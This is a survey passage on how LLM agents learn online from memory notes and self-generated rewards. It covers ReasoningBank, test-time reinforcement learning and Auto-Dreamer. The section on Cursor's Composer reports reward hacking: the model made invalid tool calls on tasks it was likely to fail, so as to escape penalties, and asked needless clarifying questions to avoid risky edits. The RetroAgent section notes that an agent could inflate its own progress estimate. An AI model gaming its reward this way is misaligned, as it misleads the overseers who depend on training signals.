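Web pages are long, so the recorded trajectory contains the agent's written thoughts instead of the pages it saw along the way. The judge therefore depends heavily on the agent's own commentary, the kind of text that misled the judges Sun and colleagues tested.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The wording of the item below is invented, but the lesson comes from Google's own account of *ReasoningBank*.

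| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Check the page before loading more results |
| Description | Avoid endless scrolling through a list that keeps growing. |
| Content | Before trying to load more results, check the identifier of the current page to make sure that the list is the right one and that scrolling leads somewhere new. |

A memory of workflows would more likely contain only the instruction to click "Load More". ReasoningBank's lessons are meant to apply to any website, so the model is instructed to leave out the names of particular sites and requests. This is a disadvantage for an agent that keeps returning to the same site. These instructions discourage the note that would help the booking agent most, "this site puts the month first". The agent could store only a general warning to check a site's date format.

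General lessons can still change what an agent does. In WebArena's shop, one task is to find the date of the user's first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked at a table of recent orders and gave the latest date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

### Results on websites and code

ReasoningBank reports results on SWE-bench Verified and on 684 WebArena tasks, which exclude the map site because it had technical problems. The table gives success rates in per cent and the average number of steps per task.

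| Benchmark and model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 | 21.1 | 19.8 |

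On WebArena, the gains are 57, 49 and 31 extra tasks. If each score comes from a single run of independent tasks, the standard error of a difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the two Gemini results are unlikely to be due to chance, while the Claude result is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains are 23 and 17 problems, with a standard error of about three percentage points. Neither of these gains would be convincing alone, but all five results are improvements.

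The agent also took fewer steps, and the saving was larger on tasks it solved than on tasks it failed. On the shop, successful attempts fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7 and failed ones from 8.7 to 7.3. This suggests that the lessons helped the agent find a direct route rather than just give up sooner. The shorter attempts offset part of the tokens used by the memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, judging and extraction used about 3,700 tokens per task, but total use rose by only 4.3%, from 50,800 tokens to 53,100.

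The researchers compared ReasoningBank with two other kinds of memory: whole trajectories (Synapse) and workflows (Agent Workflow Memory). ReasoningBank did best with all three models on WebArena. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, workflows scored 40.8%, slightly worse than no memory. All three kinds of memory used the same retrieval step, so the comparison of their contents is fair. It is less fair to Agent Workflow Memory as a system, because the original has no retrieval step.

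*ReasoningBank* also cites its results on tasks that span several websites as evidence that its lessons transfer well. There are only 29 such tasks, and the three models solved one, two and one more of them with memory than without it.

Newer models have gained less. Yan and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. They ran the tasks in three orders and averaged the scores over three kinds of task stream, two of which mixed tasks from different benchmarks in one memory. The average score rose from 56.6% to 59.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 63.9% to 65.3% with Claude Opus 4.7, but fell from 45.8% to 44.7% with GPT-5.4. The pattern was similar when each benchmark had its own memory. On SWE-bench Verified, the average change was about +1 point for Gemini, 0 for Claude and −2 for GPT-5.4.

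Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 gained nothing because it solved too few tasks to fill its memory with good experience. The original results don't fit this explanation well. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 40.5% of its tasks without memory, yet it gained the most of the three models on WebArena. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, improved from 17.1% to 24.1% on the shop. A low success rate may matter more on some benchmarks than on others, but it doesn't always prevent learning.

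### Lessons from failures

To find out what failed attempts contribute, the researchers ran the shop's 187 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and let it extract lessons only from attempts that the judge had approved. The agent scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Lessons from successes added 14 solved tasks, and lessons from failures added about six more, a gain small enough that it could be chance.

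Adding failed attempts to the other two memories raised Synapse's score only slightly, from 40.6% to 41.7%, and lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. This is probably because trajectories and workflows serve as examples to copy, and a failed attempt is a bad example. A ReasoningBank lesson can instead describe what to avoid.

Giving the agent more lessons lowered its score on the shop, at least with this retrieval method. It scored 49.7% with lessons from the most similar task, 46.0% with lessons from the two most similar tasks, and 44.4% with lessons from four. The researchers suggest that additional experiences bring in conflicts and noise.

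### Contrasting several attempts at one task

A single failed attempt often leaves the cause unclear. If the agent tries the same task several times, differences between the attempts can reveal which decision mattered. *ReasoningBank* calls this memory-aware test-time scaling, or MaTTS. ("Test-time scaling" means spending more computation on each task after training has ended.)

In the parallel version, the agent makes k separate attempts with the same lessons in its context. The model then reads all the attempts together and is told that some may have failed, but not which ones. It looks for strategies that recur in the attempts that seem to have worked and for mistakes in the others, then writes up to five lessons. In the sequential version, the agent finishes one attempt and then rechecks its work several times. Its notes and corrections also become material for the memory.

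With five parallel attempts per task, the success rate on WebArena rose from 48.8% to 51.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 53.9% to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 46.3% to 48.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores count one attempt per task, so they measure whether comparing the attempts produced better lessons and exclude the benefit of choosing the best of five answers.

The researchers measured that benefit separately on the shop's 187 tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash also picked the best of its five parallel attempts. It picked a correct attempt on 55.1% of tasks, compared with 52.4% when it had extracted lessons from each attempt separately and 42.2% when it had no memory. Rechecking a single attempt gave 54.5%, one task fewer than the parallel version. At least one of the five parallel attempts was correct on 62.1% of tasks, so on about 13 tasks the model picked a wrong attempt when a correct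 one was available.

Three percentage points on WebArena is a small gain for five attempts at every task. Like majority voting, the parallel version also requires that the agent can safely repeat the task, and it can't detect a mistake that all the attempts share.

### How much a wrong verdict costs

ReasoningBank doesn't need true outcomes, but its lessons depend on the judge's verdicts. On the shop tasks, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with WebArena's checker 72.7% of the time. To test how much the errors mattered, the researchers simulated judges of different accuracy by reversing the checker's verdict on each attempt with a fixed probability, such as 10% for a judge with 90% accuracy. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rate changed little between 70% and 90% judge accuracy.

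One reason may be that a lesson can be useful even when the attempt it came from is mislabeled. A model that mistakes a successful attempt for a failure may still write sensible advice about using filters. Contextual Experience Replay also learned from its trajectories without any labels.

However, the simulated errors were random, unlike a real judge's. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake on three similar tasks. A judge that errs at random 30% of the time would have only a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of approving all three attempts, while a judge that can't detect this kind of mistake would always approve them. Every similar task in memory would then contain the same false lesson, and the agent would keep retrieving it.

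Real memories can also contain more errors than this simulation implies. If an agent succeeds half the time and its judge is 70% accurate with random errors, 30% of the "success" lessons would come from failed attempts. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that on WebArena's shop tasks, 52.9% of the "success" lessons in ReasoningBank's memory came from failed attempts when the agent used a Gemini model, and 59.5% when it used a GPT model.

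*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier et al., 2026) measured the effect of an agent's own judging errors with a similar kind of memory. The agent, based on GPT-5-mini, worked in Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. It scored 48.3% without memory and 56.1% with lessons based on true outcomes. When it judged its own attempts, its judgments were right 70% of the time and its score was 51.2%. It therefore lost more than 60% of the gain at an accuracy that had seemed almost harmless in the simulation. The size of this loss is uncertain because the test set had only 76 tasks, each run three times. Still, the experiment is a better guide to deployment than random reversals, because the errors came from the agent itself.

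### Experiential Reflective Learning

In the standard version of Allard and colleagues' method, the model receives a true success or failure signal after each task and uses it to write a heuristic. Each heuristic consists of an analysis of the attempt and a guideline with a trigger and an action. Unlike ReasoningBank's lessons, these guidelines often name specific tools. Before a new task, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, reads the stored heuristics and selects the 20 most relevant.

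One heuristic came from a task that involved buying a craft kit, moving a dinner, emailing the guests and removing some saved properties. The agent tried to send the email to people's names, received an "Invalid email address" error, looked up the addresses and sent it successfully, but the task as a whole still failed. In the heuristic, the model blames the failed email call and advises looking up addresses first. This is good advice, but the agent had already recovered from that error, so the task may have failed for another reason. Even when the model is correctly told that an attempt failed, it still has to guess why.

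Failures were more useful here than in ReasoningBank. The agent scored 58.9% with heuristics from failed attempts alone and 49.9% with heuristics from successes alone. Nearly all the difference came from search tasks, where warnings about unproductive strategies helped most. On tasks that required a series of actions, heuristics from successes worked slightly better.

The main result is for offline learning. The agent collected heuristics on 244 tasks, then used a fixed store of those heuristics on test tasks with different contacts, files and calendars. Allard and colleagues also tried an online version, in which the agent used its heuristics while still collecting them. This raised success during collection from 53.8% to 59.9% on the search tasks and from 42.0% to 44.6% on the action tasks. But the finished store was less useful on the test tasks, where the agent scored 50.7%, compared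 with 56.1% using the offline store. The researchers suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer basic mistakes, so its later heuristics don't cover the mistakes that a new task is likely to provoke.

### Self-generated in-context examples

A simpler method is to store successful attempts whole and show them to the agent as examples. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that started with four to 18 human examples per benchmark. The agent then attempted training tasks, and the system stored each trajectory that the environment marked as successful. At every decision, the agent received the most relevant parts of the stored trajectories.

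On separate test tasks, success rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft (a game of combining elements) and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL (database queries). On ALFWorld, success reached 84% after the first 100 training tasks, and the remaining 3,400 added five points.

Sarukkai and colleagues left out failures because the agent would need to know which parts of a failed trajectory to imitate and which to avoid. Successful trajectories turned out to have a milder version of the same problem, since some contain bad decisions that happened not to matter. The researchers therefore scored each trajectory by how well the agent did when it used it as an example:

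Q(τ) = Σ o_i f_i(τ) / Σ f_i(τ),

where o_i is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and f_i(τ) is how often the agent retrieved trajectory τ during that task. They ran five copies of the process and kept the trajectory with the highest Q for each task. This raised the score on Wordcraft to 72%, though on ALFWorld it added only one point.

Both the selection of trajectories and the value of Q depend on true outcomes. An LLM judge's verdicts could replace these outcomes, but if the judge were right 72.7% of the time on both successes and failures, about 12% of the stored examples would be failures, even if the agent succeeded on 73% of its tasks.

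Whole trajectories don't always help, even when they are correct. When Allard and colleagues gave them to an agent on Gaia2, it scored 46.4%, slightly below its score without memory. ALFWorld has only six kinds of task, so a past success there often closely matches the new task.

### Trajectory-informed memory

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that can work with or without ground-truth outcome labels. When there is no label, a language model infers the outcome from signs in the trajectory, such as the agent noticing an error or correcting itself.

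The system writes three kinds of tip. Strategy tips come from attempts that went smoothly, recovery tips from errors the agent overcame, and optimization tips from successes that took too many steps. For example, if an agent empties a shopping cart by removing one item at a time, the system writes a tip to use the single command that empties it. The system can also divide a trajectory into subtasks, so that a tip about logging in to Spotify is available when the agent logs in to Venmo. It then groups similar tips and merges duplicates. If two tips conflict, the one from a successful attempt takes priority, so misjudging whether an attempt succeeded could lead the system to keep the worse tip.

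Fang and colleagues collected tips from AppWorld's training and development tasks and tested a GPT-4.1 agent on the normal test set. With these tips, the share of tasks solved rose from 69.6% to 73.2%, and the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three variants rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The agent solved six more tasks but completed eight more scenarios because its remaining failures were concentrated in fewer scenarios. Similarly, on Gaia2, heuristics mainly helped the agent solve a task on all three tries instead of only some of them.

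The choice of tips also mattered. When a simple similarity search supplied tips from only the three closest tasks, the agent solved 66.7% of the tasks, fewer than it solved without memory.

Fang and colleagues do not report a separate test without labels. Their method may lose less performance than others when labels are missing, because error messages and wasted steps appear in the trajectory whether or not anyone knows the outcome.

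The table shows which information each method uses and whether its memory was still growing during the main test.

| Method | What it reads from the environment | True outcome needed? | Memory during the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Web pages or command output | No, the agent's model judges | Grows |
| Memory-aware test-time scaling | The same, from several attempts per task | No, the model contrasts attempts | Grows |
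| Experiential Reflective Learning | Tool results, error messages and the outcome | Yes, though a weaker self-judged version exists | Fixed |
| Trajectory-informed memory | Tool results, error messages and the outcome if available | Optional, but not tested separately without it | Fixed |
| Self-generated in-context examples | Observations and the outcome | Yes | Fixed |

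## Online learning by updating the model's weights

When an online agent saves what it learns as notes, the notes take up space in its context on later tasks, and a note doesn't help if the retrieval step misses it. Training the model's weights avoids both problems, and what the agent learns lasts until further training changes it.

That persistence is also a risk, because an engineer can't simply delete a false lesson from the weights the way they could delete a bad note. All tasks share the same weights, so learning one task can make the model worse at another, which is called forgetting. Training also needs a number to maximise. Without a ground-truth reward, researchers have mostly derived this number from the agreement among the model's answers, its confidence or its users' reactions.

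### Test-time reinforcement learning

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the reward comes from a majority vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, give the following procedure:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the current model.
2. Extract the final result from each answer and take the most common result as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
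4. Choose 32 of the 64 answers and update the weights with GRPO, which favours answers that score above the group's average.
5. Repeat with further questions, taking each new vote from the updated model.

Suppose 24 of the 32 answers match the label. The average reward is 0.75, so training makes those 24 more likely and the other eight less likely. If all 32 match, the model learns nothing from that question.

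The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer, in per cent, before and after TTRL. AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
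| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics but small on GPQA. This fits the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that a model can't check facts it doesn't know.

The models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, though they trained without the answers. Training on the 30 AIME questions took 80 passes through the set and 153,600 sampled answers. A deployed agent usually gets each task once and has to respond before the next arrives. Zuo and colleagues leave such streams of data to future work. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so it hadn't just memorised its majority answers.

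### When the majority is right and when it is wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the vote does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training fully maximised the reward in each round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous version of the model, the new probability would be

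p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose a question has two possible answers and e^(1/β) = 2. Each round then doubles the odds of the majority answer. The table shows the probability of the correct answer, assuming the vote always picks the more likely answer.

| Correct answer at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

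Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. In both rows, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.92, so the reward can't distinguish the two cases.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If each answer has a 40% chance of being correct, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, but a vote over 65 answers is wrong about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes errors caused by sampling too few answers from errors caused by the model's tendency to favour a wrong answer. Its method makes smaller weight updates when the vote is split. The method matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it can't detect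 when a large majority is wrong.

A wrong label does less damage when a question has many possible answers than in the two-answer example. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

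The 92% overstates the quality of the signal. The untrained model answered only 12.9% of these questions correctly, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Suppose that, of 64 answers, 11 agree on a wrong result, four are correct and the other 49 are all different and wrong. Then 77% of the rewards are right, but training reinforces only the 11 matching wrong answers. *CoRE* (2026) warns that such errors can grow from one update to the next.

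Several proposals try to prevent this. *CoRE* describes a reward based on agreement among the lines of reasoning behind the answers, so a small but coherent group can get more weight than its share of the votes. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule answers out. Both methods still depend on the model's own output. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with external tools, which can provide evidence the model didn't already have.

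### Why training collapses

He et al. compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own output. One is the majority vote. The other four measure the model's confidence, so they can all reward a confident mistake. They are the probability of the whole answer, two versions of entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words) and self-certainty (how far that distribution is from uniform).

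The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true labels. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. This happened with nearly every combination of settings. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

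The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding whole-answer probability made the model's answers too short, because each extra word lowers the probability. The entropy rewards are averages over words, so the model could score well by repeating predictable text. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Majority voting collapsed sooner when the model sampled more answers per question. It failed within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, but lasted for the whole pass with eight or fewer.

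In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while training on a large one changes it everywhere. They conclude that test-time training on a small set is a safe use of these rewards. But a busy agent would soon attempt more than 512 different tasks, so continued training in deployment may be closer to the runs that collapsed.

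In seven models, collapse came between step 14 and step 195, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from training with true labels. He et al. propose the point of collapse as a quick, label-free test of which models are worth training. However, they define collapse as the step where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, so finding it requires the true answers. Tracking only a deployed agent's own reward would not reveal the collapse, because that reward would keep improving.

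### Whether the gains are more than sharpening

If training only sharpened what the model already preferred, its accuracy on the training questions could not exceed that of its original majority vote. TTRL models did exceed it. He and colleagues report that the original 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.8% when it took the most common of 1,024 answers, while a single answer after training was correct 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. (They label these results AIME 2024, but the trained scores match the AMC results in the original TTRL paper.)

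One reason is that the sharpening formula treats each question separately and its majority answer as fixed. In practice, training on one question changes the answers to others, and later votes come from a better model.

TTRL's gains may come partly from shorter answers rather than new mathematical knowledge. On MATH-500, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and many presumably hit the limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest problems, where concise writing is less likely to be enough, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

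He et al. also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward. Its usual answer went from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. In another experiment, they used majority answers as labels for 32 problems, chosen so that nearly all the labels were wrong. Training on these labels still improved the model's scores on AIME and AMC. With so few correct labels, the improvement must have come from a more general change, perhaps in the length, format or confidence of the answers. Overall, agreement rewards seem to help a model use its existing ability more reliably, and there is little evidence that they add knowledge.

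### Why voting does not suit most agent tasks

A vote requires a way to tell whether two attempts gave the same answer. In mathematics, a program can compare the final numbers. Many other tasks, as He and colleagues note, have no rule for comparing answers.

If the booking agent makes ten attempts, all ten may end with "The room is booked", even though some wrongly booked 3 April. A vote on the final message would reward every attempt. Comparing the actions doesn't work either, because one attempt may pick the date from a calendar and another may type it, and both may be correct. The database entries are the right thing to compare, but the agent can't see them.

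Even a sensible vote would give a single reward to a whole trajectory of perhaps 30 steps, so an attempt with 29 good actions and one wrong date would get no credit for the good actions. Voting on each step is also difficult, because attempts soon diverge and step 12 may take place on a different page in each. Zuo and colleagues list agent tasks among their plans for future work.

### Test-time self-improvement

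A single tool call is easier to handle, because the agent chooses from a list of known functions. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, use this in a method called test-time self-improvement, which has no vote:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible action. If the gap between the top two is below a threshold, the case counts as uncertain.
2. For an uncertain case, the model writes a similar request together with its own answer.
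3. A brief training run on this example changes a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.
4. The updated model handles the original request, and the program then restores the old weights.

With a threshold of 0.95, a case with probabilities of 60% and 30% would trigger training, because the gap is only 0.30. On SealTool, one of four tool-calling benchmarks, this threshold flagged 96% of the requests the model would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right.

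The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | With self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| NexusRaven | 44.0% | 50.1% |
| SealTool | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| API-Bank | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| ToolAlpaca | 37.9% | 43.7% |
| Average | 54.7% | 60.1% |

Voting over five answers, with no training, raised the average to 58.1%, only about two points below self-improvement. Combining the two gave 61.9%. On SealTool, self-improvement with 190 generated examples reached 72.4%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary training on about 13,000 official examples.

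Surprisingly, the model improves even when it writes the example's answer itself. When GPT-5-mini wrote the examples instead, the average rose by only another 0.9 points. This suggests that the model benefits mainly from practising the type of request and its format, not from new information. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Restoring the weights after each task prevents forgetting and keeps a bad example from affecting later tasks. But the agent then starts task 40 with the same weights as task 1, so it adapts to each task without the persistence that is the main attraction of a weight update.

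### Learning from users' reactions

The makers of a popular product can collect a more informative signal from the people who use it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained two of its models this way. The first, Tab, suggests an edit while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

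0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. (The real reward also depends on factors such as the size of the edit.) Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a new version and collect data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was that they saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

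*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on user interactions. The company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs its own tests on the new version and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are user reactions, so we can't tell from them whether the code had fewer hidden errors.

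Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in the reward during training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

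Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with here than in a simulation, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This is true of problems that users notice, but in both of these cases Cursor's staff had to find the cause and repair the reward.

Unlike the model's opinion of its own work, a user's reaction brings in information from outside the model. It still isn't a ground-truth reward, since people accept faulty edits they haven't checked and reject correct ones they dislike. If 80% of edits were correct, and users kept 95% of the correct edits and 60% of the faulty ones, about 14% of the kept edits, which training treats as successes, would be faulty. Large batches can average out random variation in users' reactions, but they can't correct for a kind of mistake that users regularly overlook.

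### Corrections from simulated users

*OpenClaw-RL* directly compares weight updates with written memory. Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users of a 4-billion-parameter agent. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of the users stated their preference in the opening message. Wang and colleagues counted a preference as learned once the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

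The table shows the average number of sessions this took. "Shared" means that the three users' sessions trained the same model.

| Method | One agent per user | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from ratings and hints | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Weight updates from ratings only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Weight updates from hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0 (written memory) | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee (written memory) | 15.1 | 14.9 |

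Weight updates were faster than memory only when the users shared a model. With a separate agent for each user, there was practically no difference. Ratings were available after every scored turn, while hints were rarer but more detailed, which helps explain why combining the two worked best.

The test covers only a narrow kind of learning. Simple rules decided whether a reply was satisfactory, such as whether it avoided bold text or was at least 100 tokens long. A real user could state any of these preferences in one sentence, and a good memory system should need far fewer than 14 sessions to learn it. The three preferences also applied to different jobs. If two users wanted opposite styles for the same job, a shared model could satisfy both only if its input identified the user.

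### RetroAgent and the boundary with true rewards

Some methods use self-made feedback to supplement a true reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, have an agent review each attempt, write a lesson and estimate what share of the subtasks it completed. The total reward is

R = R_ext + max(φ − Φ, 0),

where R_ext is the true reward for completing the task and φ is the agent's estimate. Φ is the highest average success rate that the agent had reached on this task in any earlier round. If an agent in WebShop finds the right product but fails to buy it, it might estimate φ = 0.6. With Φ = 0.25, it earns a bonus of 0.35 despite the failure. Once its success rate has reached 75%, the same attempt earns nothing.

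RetroAgent beat GRPO trained on the true reward alone by 18.3 points on ALFWorld and 15.4 on WebShop. This shows that self-made feedback can make a true reward more useful, but not that it can replace one, because RetroAgent still uses true outcomes. They enter the formula through both R_ext and Φ, and they also improve the agent's reviews. In one version, the agent knows the outcome when it reviews an attempt, and in the other, it is rewarded for predicting the outcome correctly. Without true outcomes, only the agent's own estimate φ would be left, and the agent could raise its reward by overrating its progress.

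## Hybrid schemes that prepare before deployment and keep learning afterwards

A developer may have a checker for practice tasks but none for the tasks users will bring. A hybrid agent could then learn from true rewards before deployment and from weaker signals afterwards. However, many published schemes still use true rewards in the later stage.

The simplest hybrid design prepares a memory before deployment and keeps adding to it afterwards. Contextual Experience Replay does this, and its hybrid agent scored about three points higher than with offline or online learning alone. Other systems alternate between collecting experience and consolidating it by merging, correcting and discarding notes. Developers can also train a model to turn experience into better behaviour, a skill it then applies to new tasks.

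### Auto-Dreamer: quick notes, slow consolidation

When a memory changes after every task, the model that writes the notes has only one new trajectory to work from. It may not notice that four earlier notes give the same advice or that two contradict each other. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, therefore separate writing notes from reorganising them:

1. The agent attempts a task, starting with up to three relevant notes in its context.
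2. A language model called the writer reads the trajectory and adds notes to the memory. Each note is a fact or a procedure, with a link to the trajectory it came from. The writer doesn't look at the existing notes.
3. After every five to ten tasks, depending on the benchmark, a second model called the consolidator receives the notes written since its last turn and any older ones that the agent retrieved in that time.
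4. The consolidator searches these notes, checks them against the original trajectories and writes a new set.
5. The new set replaces the notes that the consolidator received. Anything it left out disappears from the active memory, while the other notes stay as they were.

The consolidator learns its job beforehand, from true scores on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. It writes eight alternative sets of notes, and a fixed agent attempts some tasks with each set. The reward for a set S is

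r = U(S) + α[U(S) − E U(S′)],

where U(S) is the agent's average score with that set, S′ is the same set with some notes removed at random, and α is a weight. Suppose the agent averages 0.40 with all the notes and 0.30 with some missing. The bracket is then 0.10. If the notes repeat one another, removing a few makes little difference and the bracket is close to zero. If they are harmful, removing some raises the score and the bracket is negative.

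The table shows success rates in per cent for agents that began with an empty memory.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Best competing system | 34.1 | 58.4 | 52.0 |
| Auto-Dreamer, untrained consolidator | 31.4 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
| Auto-Dreamer, trained consolidator | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 |

Most of the gain on ScienceWorld depended on training with true rewards, but on ALFWorld the untrained consolidator achieved nearly all of it. The WebArena result is the best evidence that the skill carries over, because training on science experiments raised success on websites by 5.7 points. But that is only about seven of the 117 tasks, and Ye and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs. The trained system's lead over its best competitor on WebArena is less than one task.

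The reduction in memory size is clearer. Auto-Dreamer's final ScienceWorld memory had about 6,900 tokens, compared with 80,900 for the best competitor. Even the untrained consolidator made the memory six to eleven times smaller than the writer's notes alone.

One ScienceWorld task shows how consolidation can remove false notes. The agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. The writer's notes from earlier tasks named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived, and another note contained a mistaken instruction about an elephant. An agent with these notes repeated an impossible command 16 times. The consolidator had replaced the notes with advice to compare the available animals, and an agent with this advice succeeded in three steps.

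The same tendency to generalise can remove useful facts. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. The untrained consolidator had kept details of where things were, but the trained one had replaced them with general advice on examining objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk.

Auto-Dreamer also uses outcomes after training. The writer receives each trajectory labelled as a success or failure and has different instructions for each. On WebArena, the writer is allowed to take only concrete mistakes from failures, such as a wrong menu or date range, because general warnings to be careful lowered performance. For the comparison, Ye and colleagues also replaced ReasoningBank's self-judge with true outcomes. The results therefore can't show how well consolidation works when the agent has misjudged some of its attempts.

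### EvolveR: principles from the agent's own trajectories

*EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between improving the memory and improving the model. In the phase the paper calls offline, the weights stay fixed while the agent's model reads its recent trajectories and turns each success into a guiding principle and each failure into a warning. One guiding principle, for example, is to look up both items before answering a question that compares them. The model also merges principles with the same meaning.

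Each principle has a score,

s = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2),

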